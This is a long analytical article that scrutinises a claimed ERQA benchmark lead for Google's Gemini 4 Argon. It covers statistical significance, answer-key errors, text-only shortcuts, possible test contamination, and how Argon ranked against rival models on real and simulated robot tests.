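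| Late 2025 | Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | 52.5% | Thinking on | Qwen team |
| Nov. 2025 or later | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3% | – | BAAI |
| Nov. 2025 or later | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.3% | – | BAAI |
| Nov. 2025 or later | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.0% | – | BAAI |
| April 2026 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | None in the announcement's text | – | – |
| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | In a chart image only | – | Google |
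| Oct. 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | "Pure reasoning" | Google |

ERQA scores for the two newest robot models, ER 1.6 and ER 2, are missing here because Google's announcements did not give them in text. Graesser and Xu compared ER 1.6 with ER 1.5 and Gemini 3.0 Flash on four tasks, including instrument reading and success detection, but gave no ERQA score. Hansen and Xu reported that ER 2 had the highest ERQA accuracy, but they put the figures in an image, as Google later did with the scores of Argon's rivals.

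Qwen3-VL has the best score in the table among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alibaba has probably improved on that score since. LLM Stats, a leaderboard that collects developers' own scores, lists an Alibaba model as tied with GPT-5 for first place at 65.7%, and another with only 35 billion parameters in third. Leaderboards like this are useful for finding scores but not for ranking models. LLM Stats has verified none of its 18 results, and its top score is below the 66.0% that BAAI measured for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

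### How big the leap was

Rao presents Argon's score as evidence of a "leap in capability", which is a separate claim from being ahead of rivals. Supporting it requires an earlier score for comparison, and Rao's text does not give one.

In the table, the best score rose 11 points between February and August 2025, barely changed with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and then rose 21 points with Argon. Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 264 questions correctly and Argon about 348, so wrong answers fell from 136 to about 52. Different testers ran the two models, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole 21-point difference, because the largest gap the previous section found between two testers' scores for one model was about 9 points.

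The jump may look more sudden than it was because the table has no figures for the models in between. ER 2 came out less than three months before the ERQA claim and led the models that Google compared. Argon would be a small improvement for Google if ER 2 scored 85%, but a large one if it scored 70%. ER 2's score may be readable from the chart images.

Artificial Analysis noted in September that Argon was Google's first proprietary model above the Flash class in over seven months. On its index of general ability, Argon scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous large model, but only 12 points higher than the more recent Gemini 3.8 Flash. Part of any gain over the previous large model therefore reflects the time between the two releases.

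### Which rivals are on the chart

The chart mentioned in The Stochastic Parrot's headline, which includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models Opus and Fable, is the table of general benchmarks in Google's main launch post. The Stochastic Parrot counted 19 rows in the table. Argon had the best score outright on 13, tied on one and trailed on five.

It would be easy to assume that the ERQA chart shows the same three rivals. Nothing in Rao's text or The Stochastic Parrot's article supports that, and neither one gives the ERQA chart's models or scores in words. That also makes it impossible to list what the chart omits. A reader who opens the image can check for the models that would test the claim best:

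- GPT-6 Astra, which tied with Argon on the Artificial Analysis index.
- GPT-6.1 Sol, which was one point behind on the same index and cost much less to run. A chart with only one model from each company could easily leave it out.
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Google left out of the launch table although it came close to Argon on the Vals Index.
- Gemini Robotics ER 2, the previous leader by Google's own account.
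- The best current Qwen model, since Alibaba reports ERQA scores regularly.

If the chart lacks several of these models, "every other frontier model" means only the models Google compared. The launch table is mildly reassuring because Google included five rows in which Argon lost. A single-benchmark chart in a robotics post gives Google less room to show such losses.

### The 15-test average

The headline score for ER 1.5 is an average over 15 academic tests, including ERQA, and could easily be mistaken for an ERQA score. Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, announced the model with a bar chart of these averages. ER 1.5 scored just over 60, ahead of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, the first Gemini Robotics-ER and GPT-5 nano, in that order.

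According to *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, spatial reasoning tests make up half of the average, and question answering about images and video makes up the other half. Judging by their names, four of the 15 tests belong in the first half: Point-Bench, RefSpatial, RoboSpatial-Pointing and Where2Place. Tests of this kind require a model to mark a location in a picture. The other eleven, including ERQA and BLINK, would then make up the second half.

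If the tests within each half count equally, each pointing test makes up 12.5% of the average and ERQA about 4.5%. A model that gained 10 points on ERQA alone would raise its average by less than half a point, while the same gain on one pointing test would raise it by 1.25 points.

ER 1.5, the robotics specialist, had the highest average score, but GPT-5 beat it on ERQA by 17 questions on Google's figures, or by about 44 using OpenAI's score for GPT-5. Google's statement that ER 1.5 had the best overall result was consistent with its data, but it did not mean that ER 1.5 led on ERQA.

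Argon's claimed lead is on ERQA alone, so it does not show that Argon would lead on the 15-test average, where pointing counts for much more.

### Scores from different testers

The table should list who ran each test, because the two GPT-5 rows differ by about 27 questions. If Google tested a rival itself for the October chart, the rival's score may be lower than its maker would have got. If Google copied the makers' scores instead, the test settings may not match those used for Argon.

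Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 45.8% on ERQA when Google tested it in February 2025, but Claude Opus 4.1, a newer and generally stronger model, scored 34.8% when the Qwen team tested it later that year. Anthropic's models may have gotten worse at this kind of question, but a loss of 44 correct answers is hard to believe. A difference in the prompt or in how the images were handled is a more likely cause. A developer that copied the 34.8% into a chart would make Anthropic look much further behind than it probably was.

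Outside runs can score higher than the developer's. BAAI measured Gemini 2.5 Pro at 57.3%, which is above Google's own score and 2 points above the Qwen team's. Google's and the Qwen team's scores were within a point of each other.

Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* describes a good way to handle this problem. For the launch of its model Muse Spark, Meta compared it with one model each from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on a set of tests that included ERQA. The procedure for ERQA was as follows:

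1. Use all 400 questions, with one attempt at each.
2. Set each model to its highest reasoning effort.
3. Instruct the model to reason step by step and put a single letter in a box at the end.
4. Count an answer as right only if the letter matches the key exactly.
5. For each rival, compare the result with the score that its maker published, if there is one, and report the higher of the two.

The last step protects rivals from a tester who does not know how to get the best out of their models. Under Meta's rule, Google would have reported 65.7% for GPT-5 in 2025 instead of 59.0%. The rule can slightly inflate rivals' scores, because the better of two scores is sometimes higher by luck, but this makes a lead over them more convincing. The methodology document covers only the procedure, not the scores, and Rao's post has no equivalent.

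Even Meta's rule does not equalize the amount of thinking. On the Artificial Analysis index, Argon generated an average of 62,000 tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra 27,000, each at its highest setting. Those tasks are not ERQA questions, but if the pattern carries over, a chart with every model at its maximum would compare a model that thinks at length with a briefer one. That comparison is fair for judging which model can give the best answers, but less useful to someone whose robot needs a quick reply.

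### A score of 83% on a test with a similar name

Yang and Fernando (2026), in *ERQA-Plus*, report 83.4% for the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking on ERQA-Plus, a different test from both ERQA and BAAI's ERQA+. The score is within 4 points of Argon's ERQA score, but the two are not directly comparable.

Yang and Fernando took the 630 pictures from ERQA, added 81 from other collections and had GPT-4o write new questions about them. Gemini 3 Pro judged the draft questions, GPT-4o revised them, and people assessed their quality. The resulting set has 1,766 questions, more than half about spatial relations or object properties.

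These questions are much easier for current models. Qwen3-VL 8B scored 81.9% on ERQA-Plus, but only 42.25% on the original ERQA when *Metric-Bench* tested it. Since most of the pictures are the same, nearly all of that 40-point difference must come from the questions and answer options. This also means that ERQA's difficulty comes more from Google's questions than from recognizing what is in the pictures.

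People will probably keep confusing the three names. BAAI's results page lists 57.3 in two neighboring columns, as Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score on ERQA+ and as Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on ERQA.

### General models and robot specialists

Argon, a general model, outscored models specialized for embodied reasoning on ERQA. This is less surprising than it looks, because general models have led on ERQA for most of the test's existence.

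Gemini 2.0 Pro Experimental, a general model, led ERQA in February 2025. *Gemini Robotics* introduced Google's first ER model but did not include that model in its table of ERQA results. By August, OpenAI's general models led. ER 1.5 trailed GPT-5 in September, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview later slightly exceeded GPT-5's score in BAAI's run. In July 2026, ER 2 became the first of Google's specialist robotics models that the company announced as the leader on ERQA itself. If Argon did beat ER 2, that lead lasted less than eleven weeks.

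That "if" is necessary because Rao may not have counted ER 2 as a frontier model. Google's Hansen and Xu wrote of ER 2 beating "other frontier models" on safety tests, which suggests that they considered it one, but this is weak evidence of what Rao meant because they were writing about a different test.

Specialist training makes a large difference to some skills. The first Gemini Robotics-ER was a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training, so comparing the two shows fairly clearly what the training added. The Gemini Robotics Team compared them on three pointing tests, in which a model gets credit if its point falls within the right area.

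| Test | What the model points to | Gemini Robotics-ER | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paco-LVIS | Parts of objects | 71.3% | 46.1% | 16.2% |
| Pixmo-Point | Things in pictures from the web | 49.5% | 25.8% | 5.0% |
| Where2Place | Free space indoors | 45.0% | 33.8% | 20.6% |

The training raised pointing scores by 11 to 25 points. GPT-4o was far behind even the general model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, at pointing, yet their ERQA scores were nearly the same when they answered directly, at 47.0% and 46.3% respectively. ERQA barely measures pointing, because it has few pointing questions and the published example already provides the dots. A specialist model can therefore be much better at pointing, which a robot needs for grasping, and gain very little on ERQA.

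Other kinds of spatial training have also had small effects. *Metric-Bench* describes MetricReasoner, a version of Qwen3-VL 8B trained to judge distances indoors. It scored 44.00% on ERQA, answering 7 more questions correctly than the original Qwen model. VST-7B-RL, another model with spatial training, scored 40.25%, below the original Qwen model.

Improvements in general models seem to raise ERQA scores. Hansen and Xu credited ER 2's improvement in visual question answering to "Gemini's advancements in multi-modal understanding", meaning progress in the underlying general model. If ER 2 owed much of its ERQA result to Gemini 3.5 Flash, a larger, newer Gemini could be expected to score higher.

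Google's 2025 paper *Gemini Robotics 1.5* argued that strong thinking in a frontier model "does not necessarily translate into effective embodied reasoning", because Gemini 2.5 Flash had gained so little from a larger thinking budget on the 15 tests. Argon's ERQA score is evidence against a strong version of that view, at least for the part of embodied reasoning that ERQA covers. It does not refute the view entirely, because Google may have trained Argon on plenty of robot data even though it sells Argon as a general-purpose model.

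ER 2 and Argon differ in size as well as specialization, because ER 2 is a Flash-class model and Argon is not. A fairer test of specialist training would compare ER 2 with the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash, or Argon with a hypothetical ER model built on it.

ER 2, the smaller specialist model, also has practical advantages that an accuracy score doesn't measure. In one of Hansen and Xu's tests, models had to find the exact video frame of an event, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee. ER 2 was right 91.3% of the time and missed the moment by 0.96 seconds on average. Hansen and Xu wrote that it "competes closely" with much larger models on this test, at four times the speed and a fraction of the computing cost. They could therefore recommend ER 2 for robots without it being more accurate than every large model. By the same reasoning, Argon's lead on ERQA is not a strong reason for a robotics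 company to drop ER 2.

### Whether the lead still stands

Rao's claim predates Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, so it is not evidence that Argon beats any of them.

Argon still leads unless one of these models has scored above 87% on ERQA. Whether any has is an open question, but there are reasons to expect a new leader. General progress has driven most of the gains on this test, and earlier leaders did not hold the top spot for long. Argon also failed to answer about 52 questions correctly, which leaves room for a better model to score higher, although the answer key may be wrong on some of them.

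The absence of a published score for a newer model would not show that Argon is better either, because developers choose which benchmarks to report. Google itself gave no ERQA figure in the text of its announcement of ER 1.6. An outsider could provide a better comparison than any of the companies' charts by running all five models with the same prompt and at stated reasoning levels. By Google's account, Argon led the models Google had compared as of 13 October 2026.

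## Deciding whether the lead is larger than the error

An ERQA score is an estimate of how well a model would do on questions of this kind. Google could have written a different 400, and Argon would have found some sets a little easier than others. The standard error measures the typical size of that effect. Its formula is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. For Argon, that gives:

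√(0.87 × 0.13 / 400) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so Argon's interval runs from about 83.7% to 90.3%, or 335 to 361 correct answers. The formula assumes that the questions are independent. If Google wrote several questions about one scene, a model that misreads the scene could miss them all, and the true interval would be wider.

The difference between two models' scores has a larger error than either score alone, because luck affects both. Suppose a rival scored 82%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.7² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points. The lead would then have to reach 5 points to be distinguishable from luck, which puts a rival at 82% right on the border.

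Argon's lead over older models is larger than the error. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 66%, which is 21 points lower, or about seven standard errors. Argon's lead over current rivals is less certain because their scores may be much closer.

### Comparing two models question by question

Treating the scores as independent wastes information, because the models answered the same questions and an easy set would raise both scores. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't show which model is better, so a paired comparison uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

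Here is an invented example with two models, A and B:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 318 | 30 |
| A wrong | 18 | 34 |

A scores 87% and B scores 84%. On 48 questions only one of them is correct, A on 30 and B on 18. If the models were equally good, each of these questions would be like a coin toss, and the typical gap between the two counts would be √48, or about 7. The actual gap is 12, so z = 12/√48 ≈ 1.7. This is below the usual threshold of 1.96, which chance alone would exceed about 5% of the time.

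If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, only one model would be right on about 99 questions, and the 12-question lead would give a z of only 12/√99, or 1.2. In practice, models tend to miss the same questions, which leaves fewer that only one gets right and makes the same lead more convincing. With only 20 such questions, split 16 to 4, z would be 12/√20, or 2.7.

This is McNemar's test. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) reports a decisive result outside spatial reasoning. It compared a new format for presenting research to AI agents with a baseline on 450 questions. Agents answered 141 questions correctly only with the new format and 18 only with the baseline, which gives a z of about 9.8.

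Small leads can also pass a paired test. *SpatialDuet* (2026) reports a lead of 2.5 points over its stronger component model on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial questions about indoor videos. The paired 95% interval runs from 0.7 to 4.7 points, which excludes zero. The researchers calculated it over whole scenes, which accounts for related questions.

The paired test for Argon requires each model's answer to every question, and Google has not published those answers. Rao gives the rivals' scores only in the chart image, so the table below covers several possible scores for the runner-up.

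| Runner-up's score | Argon's lead in questions | z if treated as independent | Lead passes the paired test if the models disagree on fewer than about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 8 | 0.8 | 17 questions |
| 84% | 12 | 1.2 | 38 questions |
| 82% | 20 | 2.0 | 105 questions |
| 80% | 28 | 2.7 | Always passes |

A lead of five questions or fewer can't be statistically significant at the 5% level, even if the runner-up answered no question correctly that Argon missed. Five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16, or about 6% of the time. Also, when several models are nearly equal, the one with the highest score is likely to have had questions that happened to suit it.

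A near tie on ERQA can also hide a real difference. BAAI measured GPT-5 at 59.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 57.3%, a gap of only 8 questions. On the 800 harder questions of ERQA+, GPT-5 scored 45.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35.1%, a gap of about four standard errors. Some of that gap may come from how the team filtered its questions. It removed those that a language model could answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro's description of the picture, and these probably included questions that suited Gemini.

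Scores for the same model can differ between testers by more than any of these margins. *SPARC* (2026), a paper on spatial training data for robots, lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 48.3% on ERQA, 9 points below BAAI's figure. If both figures cover the same 400 questions, the choice of questions can't explain that gap. If a rival's score in Google's chart is too low by that much, a lead could pass every test above and still be false.

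### Correcting for guesses

Some of Argon's 348 right answers may have been lucky guesses. If every question had four options, a model that solved 331 questions and guessed at random on the other 69 would get about 17 of those right, for a total of 348. Corrected for guessing, Argon's score would be (0.87 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.83.

That probably overstates Argon's corrected score a little, because many of the questions have only two options. BAAI pointed this out but didn't give a count. If a quarter of the questions had two options and the rest had four, chance would be 31% and Argon's corrected score would be 0.81. If half had two, the corrected score would be 0.79.

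The correction assumes that a model either works out the answer or guesses at random from all four options. A model that can rule out two options falls between these cases, so the corrected figure is only a rough guide. The correction also doesn't affect whether Argon leads, because it multiplies the gap between two models and the error on that gap by the same factor.

### How high a score could go

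Argon's 87% is hard to judge without a human score for comparison, and *Gemini Robotics* introduced ERQA without one. The nearest substitute is the 91.0% that people scored on the test in *Seeing Across Views*, which has similar subject matter and shows robot scenes from several cameras. If people did equally well on ERQA, Argon would be 4 points behind them, but the two tests may differ in difficulty.

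The answer key also limits the score. A perfect model loses a point wherever the key is wrong, and may lose one where a question has two defensible answers. Google's team labeled ERQA by hand but gave no error rate, so the best evidence comes from other visual tests:

- For *CHIRP* (2025), researchers checked 100 random questions from GQA, a large test of questions about pictures, and found 9 wrong answers in the key. In 100 questions from TextVQA, which is about text in pictures, they found 5 with problems.
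- *MindEdit-Bench* (2026) is closer to ERQA in subject. In its spatial editing task, reviewers rejected 23 of 200 candidate questions as ambiguous or mislabeled. An automatic pipeline had produced the candidates, so ERQA's hand-labeled questions may well have fewer faults.

Suppose 5% of the answers in ERQA's key, or 20, are wrong. A model that always chose the correct option would then score 95%. If those 20 questions instead had two good answers each, the model would match the key on about half of them and score about 97.5%. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) used similar reasoning for a test of public health knowledge, estimating that 5.5% of the questions were invalid and that the highest attainable score was about 97%.

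If the highest achievable score were 95%, Argon would be 8 points from the top instead of 13. If its 52 wrong answers included all 20 faulty questions, its accuracy on the 380 sound ones would be 91.6%. Faulty questions are probably overrepresented among the wrong answers. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that labeling errors are more common among the images that models get wrong. Anyone with access to Argon could run ERQA and check the 50 or so misses by hand to get a useful estimate of the remaining room for improvement.

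Errors in the answer key mostly narrow the gaps between the top models' scores. To lead Argon by 5 points, a future model would need 368 right answers, so it could miss only 12 of the 380 sound questions. If only 380 questions are sound, a score well above 95% would be suspicious, because the model would have to match many wrong answers, which is easiest if it has seen the key.

### Answering without the pictures

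An image-free baseline is the score a model gets from the text of the questions alone. If this score is far above chance, the test partly measures common sense or skill at spotting patterns in the options. The Gemini Robotics Team introduced ERQA without such a baseline.

The lowest ERQA scores are some indirect evidence that the test has few clues a small model would exploit. *SPARC* lists two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and RoboBrain 2.0, at 30.3% each with the pictures available, which is close to chance for a test with many yes-or-no questions. A much stronger model might still find clues that those two missed.

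On other tests, the problem ranges from nonexistent to severe. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested four frontier models on six widely used visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and medical tests were among the worst affected. At that rate, Argon would score between 61% and 70% on ERQA without the images. This is hard to believe, since most models in 2025 scored less than that with them. The text of some questions, such as which colored point matches another, also contains almost no information about the answer.

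Tests closer to ERQA have shown smaller effects. *Answering Without Arriving* (2026) audited 800 questions for agents that move through buildings. A model scored 45.4% without images and 39.0% when given only the answer options, compared with 33.0% by chance.

In *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026) replaced the pictures in 13 spatial tests with plain gray images. ERQA was not among them. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 62.7% to 38.6%, which was no better than guessing. However, seven of the eight reasoning models that other developers had trained from it scored 41–44% on the gray images. Some apparent gains in reasoning about a scene may therefore come from better guessing based on the text. This could also apply to Argon's ERQA score, which Google attributes to "pure reasoning".

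Kancheti and colleagues then added the option "Cannot determine from the image" and made it the right answer. The original Qwen model chose it 76% of the time, and GThinker, one of the reasoning models, less than 6% of the time. Another reasoning model, ViGoRL, described a cave below some trees and gave its coordinates, although the picture was blank.

A model may answer a question about a picture correctly without using the picture. In *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on two sets of yes-or-no spatial questions. They checked whether the real picture gave a model's answer more support than a blank picture or the text alone. In 13–26% of cases, the answer was correct but the picture added no support.

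The type of question also matters a lot. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) reports that replacing the picture with a gray image cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on left-right questions from 82% to 49%, about chance. On depth questions, the model scored lower with the real picture (31%) than with the gray one (45%), so it was using the picture but misreading it. An average over all of ERQA's categories could hide similar differences.

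There is good evidence, however, that shortcuts are not inevitable in spatial tests. *Lost on Campus* (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B its spatial questions as text only, and the model did little better than chance or always giving the most common answer.

A model can also keep a good score after shortcuts are removed from a test. A cleaned version of VSI-Bench leaves out questions that a model can answer from non-visual patterns. The two models in *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) scored 6.3 points lower on this version, falling from about 63% to about 57%. *SpatialDuet* led an older model by 6.9 points on the ordinary test and by about the same on the cleaned one, so the shortcuts that had raised both systems' scores had not created the gap between them.

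The same could be true of Argon's lead, but only a direct test would settle it. Giving Argon and its closest rival only the text of all 400 questions would be cheap and would show whether Argon is better at guessing without the images.

### Whether the models had seen the questions

Google released ERQA in March 2025, so any model trained since then may have the questions in its training data. *Gemini Robotics* prints five of them with the answers and gives worked reasoning for two. Those five are worth only 1.25 points, but the downloadable dataset contains all 400 questions, so it is the larger concern.

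Test questions can get into training data by accident. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a search for material related to 30 benchmarks in the data used for the later stages of the models' training. The developers searched for similar meaning as well as identical wording, because a simple text search misses paraphrases and translations. They removed samples that matched 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total. The same share of ERQA would be 24 questions.

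In an experiment reported in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers deliberately trained a small Qwen model on three full repetitions of six language benchmarks, mixed with ordinary data. The model scored an average of 10.8 points higher on those benchmarks than the same model trained on a similar amount of clean data. Accidental exposure probably adds less. *IronLLM* (2026) compared its models' scores on original benchmarks with their scores after removing questions that overlapped with the training data, and most differed by less than 2.5 points. Both results are for language tests, and *IronLLM*'s check covers only the overlaps its developers detected.

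A model can also gain from practice on questions that resemble those in the test. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that after a video model was trained on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 without them. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from learning patterns in the answers, such as "2" being the answer to more than half of the counting questions. *Beyond 3D VQAs* (2026) reports that training that raised VSI-Bench scores lowered scores on other spatial tests. ERQA's questions are more varied, so they should offer fewer patterns to learn.

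The best check on ERQA itself is how models do on newly written questions, and BAAI has results for ten models on both ERQA and ERQA+, which has new questions. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 came first and second on both tests, and each of the other eight models only swapped places with a neighbor. Memorized answers would probably have changed the order more. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the newest of the ten, also had the smallest drop on the new questions, about 9 points. A model whose ERQA score came from memorized answers should have dropped more than the others.

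These results are reassuring about Google's late-2025 model, but not about Argon, which came out almost a year later. Argon's score on ERQA+ would be informative, especially compared with a close rival's.

If exposure added as much to Argon's score as it did in the deliberate experiment, it would explain about half of the 21-point rise since Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It could account for all of a 3- or 4-point lead over a current rival if Argon had seen more of the test than the rival had, although the rival's developer has had access to the same public questions.

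## How the same models rank when they control robots

Memorized answers are much less useful on a robot than on a public exam, because objects are never in exactly the same place twice. Robot trials are therefore a separate check on the significance of Argon's ERQA lead. Two groups tested Argon against its main rivals in October 2026, and it came third in one comparison and last of four in the other.

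### Google's demonstrations

Rao's post includes other demonstrations on real robots. Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, picks up soda cans, steps on the pedal of a bin and drops them in. A humanoid made by Apptronik throws beanbags in a game of cornhole. Like the mug video, the Spot video shows that Argon can complete a whole task at least once, but Rao again gives no success rate. Argon also had help, because the prompt instructed it to use an existing "spot-mobile-manipulation skill" and to have two extra agents check the positions of the foot and hand before it acted.

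Demonstrations of this kind can't rank models, because each company chooses the task and which attempt to show. In September, an OpenAI employee had GPT-6 Astra paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the impressive result came after five iterations. A video of only the last iteration would have looked like a success on the first try.

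### A real arm and eight tasks

Artificial Analysis published AA-Robotics v0.1 on 14 October, the day after Google's claim. Models controlled a real robot arm on eight zero-shot tasks, using images from four cameras. Each model had its own coding harness, in which it could write and run programs to move the arm. Attempts that fell short of the goal earned partial credit.

| Model | Score | Difference from Argon |
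|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4 | +14.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.6 | +9.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 55.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.8 | −6.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.3 | −9.0 |

The arm separated Astra, Sol and Argon, which were within a point of each other on the company's general index.

The test has only eight tasks, though, so one task can affect a score a lot. If all eight count equally, each is worth 12.5 points, so Argon trails Astra by little more than one task and leads Opus by about half a task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which introduced the company's next robot test, describes this one, v0.1, as a preview.

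Partial credit also means 55.3 is not a success rate. A model that repeatedly picks up an object but never gets it to the right place can earn points without completing any attempt.

### RoboColiseum: four models with one harness

RoboColiseum, a simulated test that opened to outside teams in August 2026, allows a comparison without the difference in harnesses. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, connected Argon, Astra, Sol and Opus 5.5 to it through the same software, Agent2Act, which works in a loop:

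1. The model receives current camera pictures, the measured position of the robot and a short history of its earlier decisions and their effects. It can also ask for depth readings, to which the simulator adds noise.
2. It replies with an objective, several candidate movements, a gripper command and a description of what it expects to see afterward.
3. Agent2Act checks which movements the robot can physically make and carries out the highest-ranked one that passes. If none passes, the model gets the reasons and tries again.
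4. A new picture arrives, together with a summary of how far the actual movement differed from the requested one.

The models got general instructions for the robot but no hints about particular tasks. This is less help than Argon had in Google's mug demonstration.

Huang and colleagues divide the tasks into four tracks. Instruction following requires picking the right object by color, number or a logical condition. Spatial reasoning covers relative positions, sorting and stacking. General manipulation includes pouring, scooping and opening a door. Robustness repeats instruction-following tasks with changes such as lower image quality or a moved camera. Each task's score is an average over its steps, so partial progress counts here too. The overall score is the average of the four track scores.

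The table includes four dedicated policies from the public leaderboard, which developers trained for robot control. All scores are percentages.

| Model | Type | Overall | Instructions | Spatial | Manipulation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon | Policy | 77.5 | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied | Policy | 76.9 | 89.1 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 79.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 76.3 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 |
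| GPT-6 Astra | General | 76.0 | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | General | 70.9 | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 |
| DM0.5 | Policy | 70.8 | 84.4 | 61.5 | 63.7 | 73.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | General | 66.9 | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 |
| GigaBrain-0.7 | Policy | 65.0 | 81.7 | 47.3 | 63.2 | 68.0 |

Astra, Sol and Opus all beat the best policy on spatial reasoning, though the testers had not trained them on these tasks. Argon beat three of the four policies but not HiDream-O1-Embodied. On general manipulation, which includes pouring and scooping, even the worst policy scored 16 points higher than the best general model.

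Argon trailed its rivals most in the areas where an ERQA leader should do well. It was only 1.2 points behind Sol on manipulation, but 8.3 behind on spatial reasoning and 9.6 behind on instructions. Its largest deficit against Opus was 13 points, on spatial reasoning. These results do not fit the simplest explanation of Argon's low rank, which is that it understands scenes best but handles objects badly.

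Even the spatial track requires a good grip, which is one reason for caution. All four general models scored zero on stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grasp the rim until they ran out of steps. This failure does not explain the gap between Argon and Opus, which averaged about 79% and 94% on the other seven spatial tasks, but smaller errors of grip or placement could explain some of it.

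In one task in the instruction-following track, much like Google's mug demonstration, the robot has to pick up an object and turn its wrist to straighten it. Argon scored 60%, its worst result in that track, while Astra scored 98%. Google's video shows that Argon can do this kind of task, but the simulation suggests that it is much less reliable than Astra, at least without the sample commands in Google's prompt.

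#### Less thinking for Argon

The main reason to doubt Argon's last place is that it ran at medium reasoning effort, while the other three models ran at high. Huang and colleagues chose medium because Argon responded too slowly at high for a large batch of tests over their connection. Argon finished 4 points behind Sol, and thinking settings have changed some models' ERQA scores by much more than that, so high effort might have moved Argon into third place. It would have needed more than 9 extra points to catch Opus or Astra.

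Even at medium effort, Argon used more tokens in total than the other three models, although the total may include text and pictures that it read as well as its own thinking. Opus used the fewest. Because Argon's tokens are cheap, its estimated cost was still only slightly above Sol's and well below Astra's. Argon's slow responses are a disadvantage for a robot, even if they make this a poor test of what it could do with unlimited time.

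#### Where single tasks decide the order

Argon had the best score of the four models on package sorting, at 56%, and on continuous sorting, where none scored above 7%. It scored zero on holding a pot, while Opus scored 60%. Without that task, Argon's manipulation average would rise to about 43%, just above Sol's.

Argon also beat Sol on robustness, but it was ahead under only one of the five kinds of change, poor image quality, according to 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test. That condition combined missing frames, a blocked lens and visual noise. Sol fell from 95.5% to about 18%, while Argon lost 26 points and Opus 20. ERQA has some small pictures, but its format doesn't include a camera dropping frames halfway through a task.

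Huang and colleagues attribute most of the manipulation failures to a limited understanding of *affordances*, the ways an object can be held or used. In a trial outside the ranking, Astra approached the pot awkwardly when it had only the original instruction. After the researchers explained how to grip it, Astra lined up both hands with the handles and held the pot more steadily. So part of the apparent clumsiness was missing knowledge, which a picture question could test. Other failures look more like a lack of precision, as when Astra picked up a phone-charging connector but could not line it up with the port.

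#### How well the simulation matches real robots

*RoboColiseum* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real scores for 22 combinations of robot and task and reports a very high correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. A promotional article by 新智元, *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, puts the match between simulation and reality at 89.5%, so the figure seems to depend on what is included in the calculation.

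Either figure supports using the simulator to find out which tasks are hard. It is weaker support for the order of the four general models, because tasks that are easy in both settings can produce a high correlation by themselves, even if the simulator favors one model's way of grasping over another's.

### Taking away feedback, depth and history

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of Agent2Act to see which ones mattered. They did this only with Astra, at high effort and on a small set of tasks. The figures in the table are from 机器之心, except the run times for the feedback test, which are from 新智元.

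| What the researchers removed | Success rate before and after | Extra work for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of how far each movement missed | 90% → 80% | Decisions per task rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and time from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes |
| Depth readings | 90% → 80% | Movement steps rose from 118.8 to 158.2 |
| History of earlier actions | 4 of 4 → 2 of 4 | Decisions rose from 27.5 to 66.5, and time from 64.7 to 131.8 minutes |

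The success rates barely distinguish the setups. There were ten tasks in the feedback and depth tests, so if Astra tried each once, the drop from 90% to 80% is one more failure. The number of decisions Astra needed is more informative. Without the summary of its errors, Astra could still see the scene and usually finished the job, but it needed twice as many decisions.

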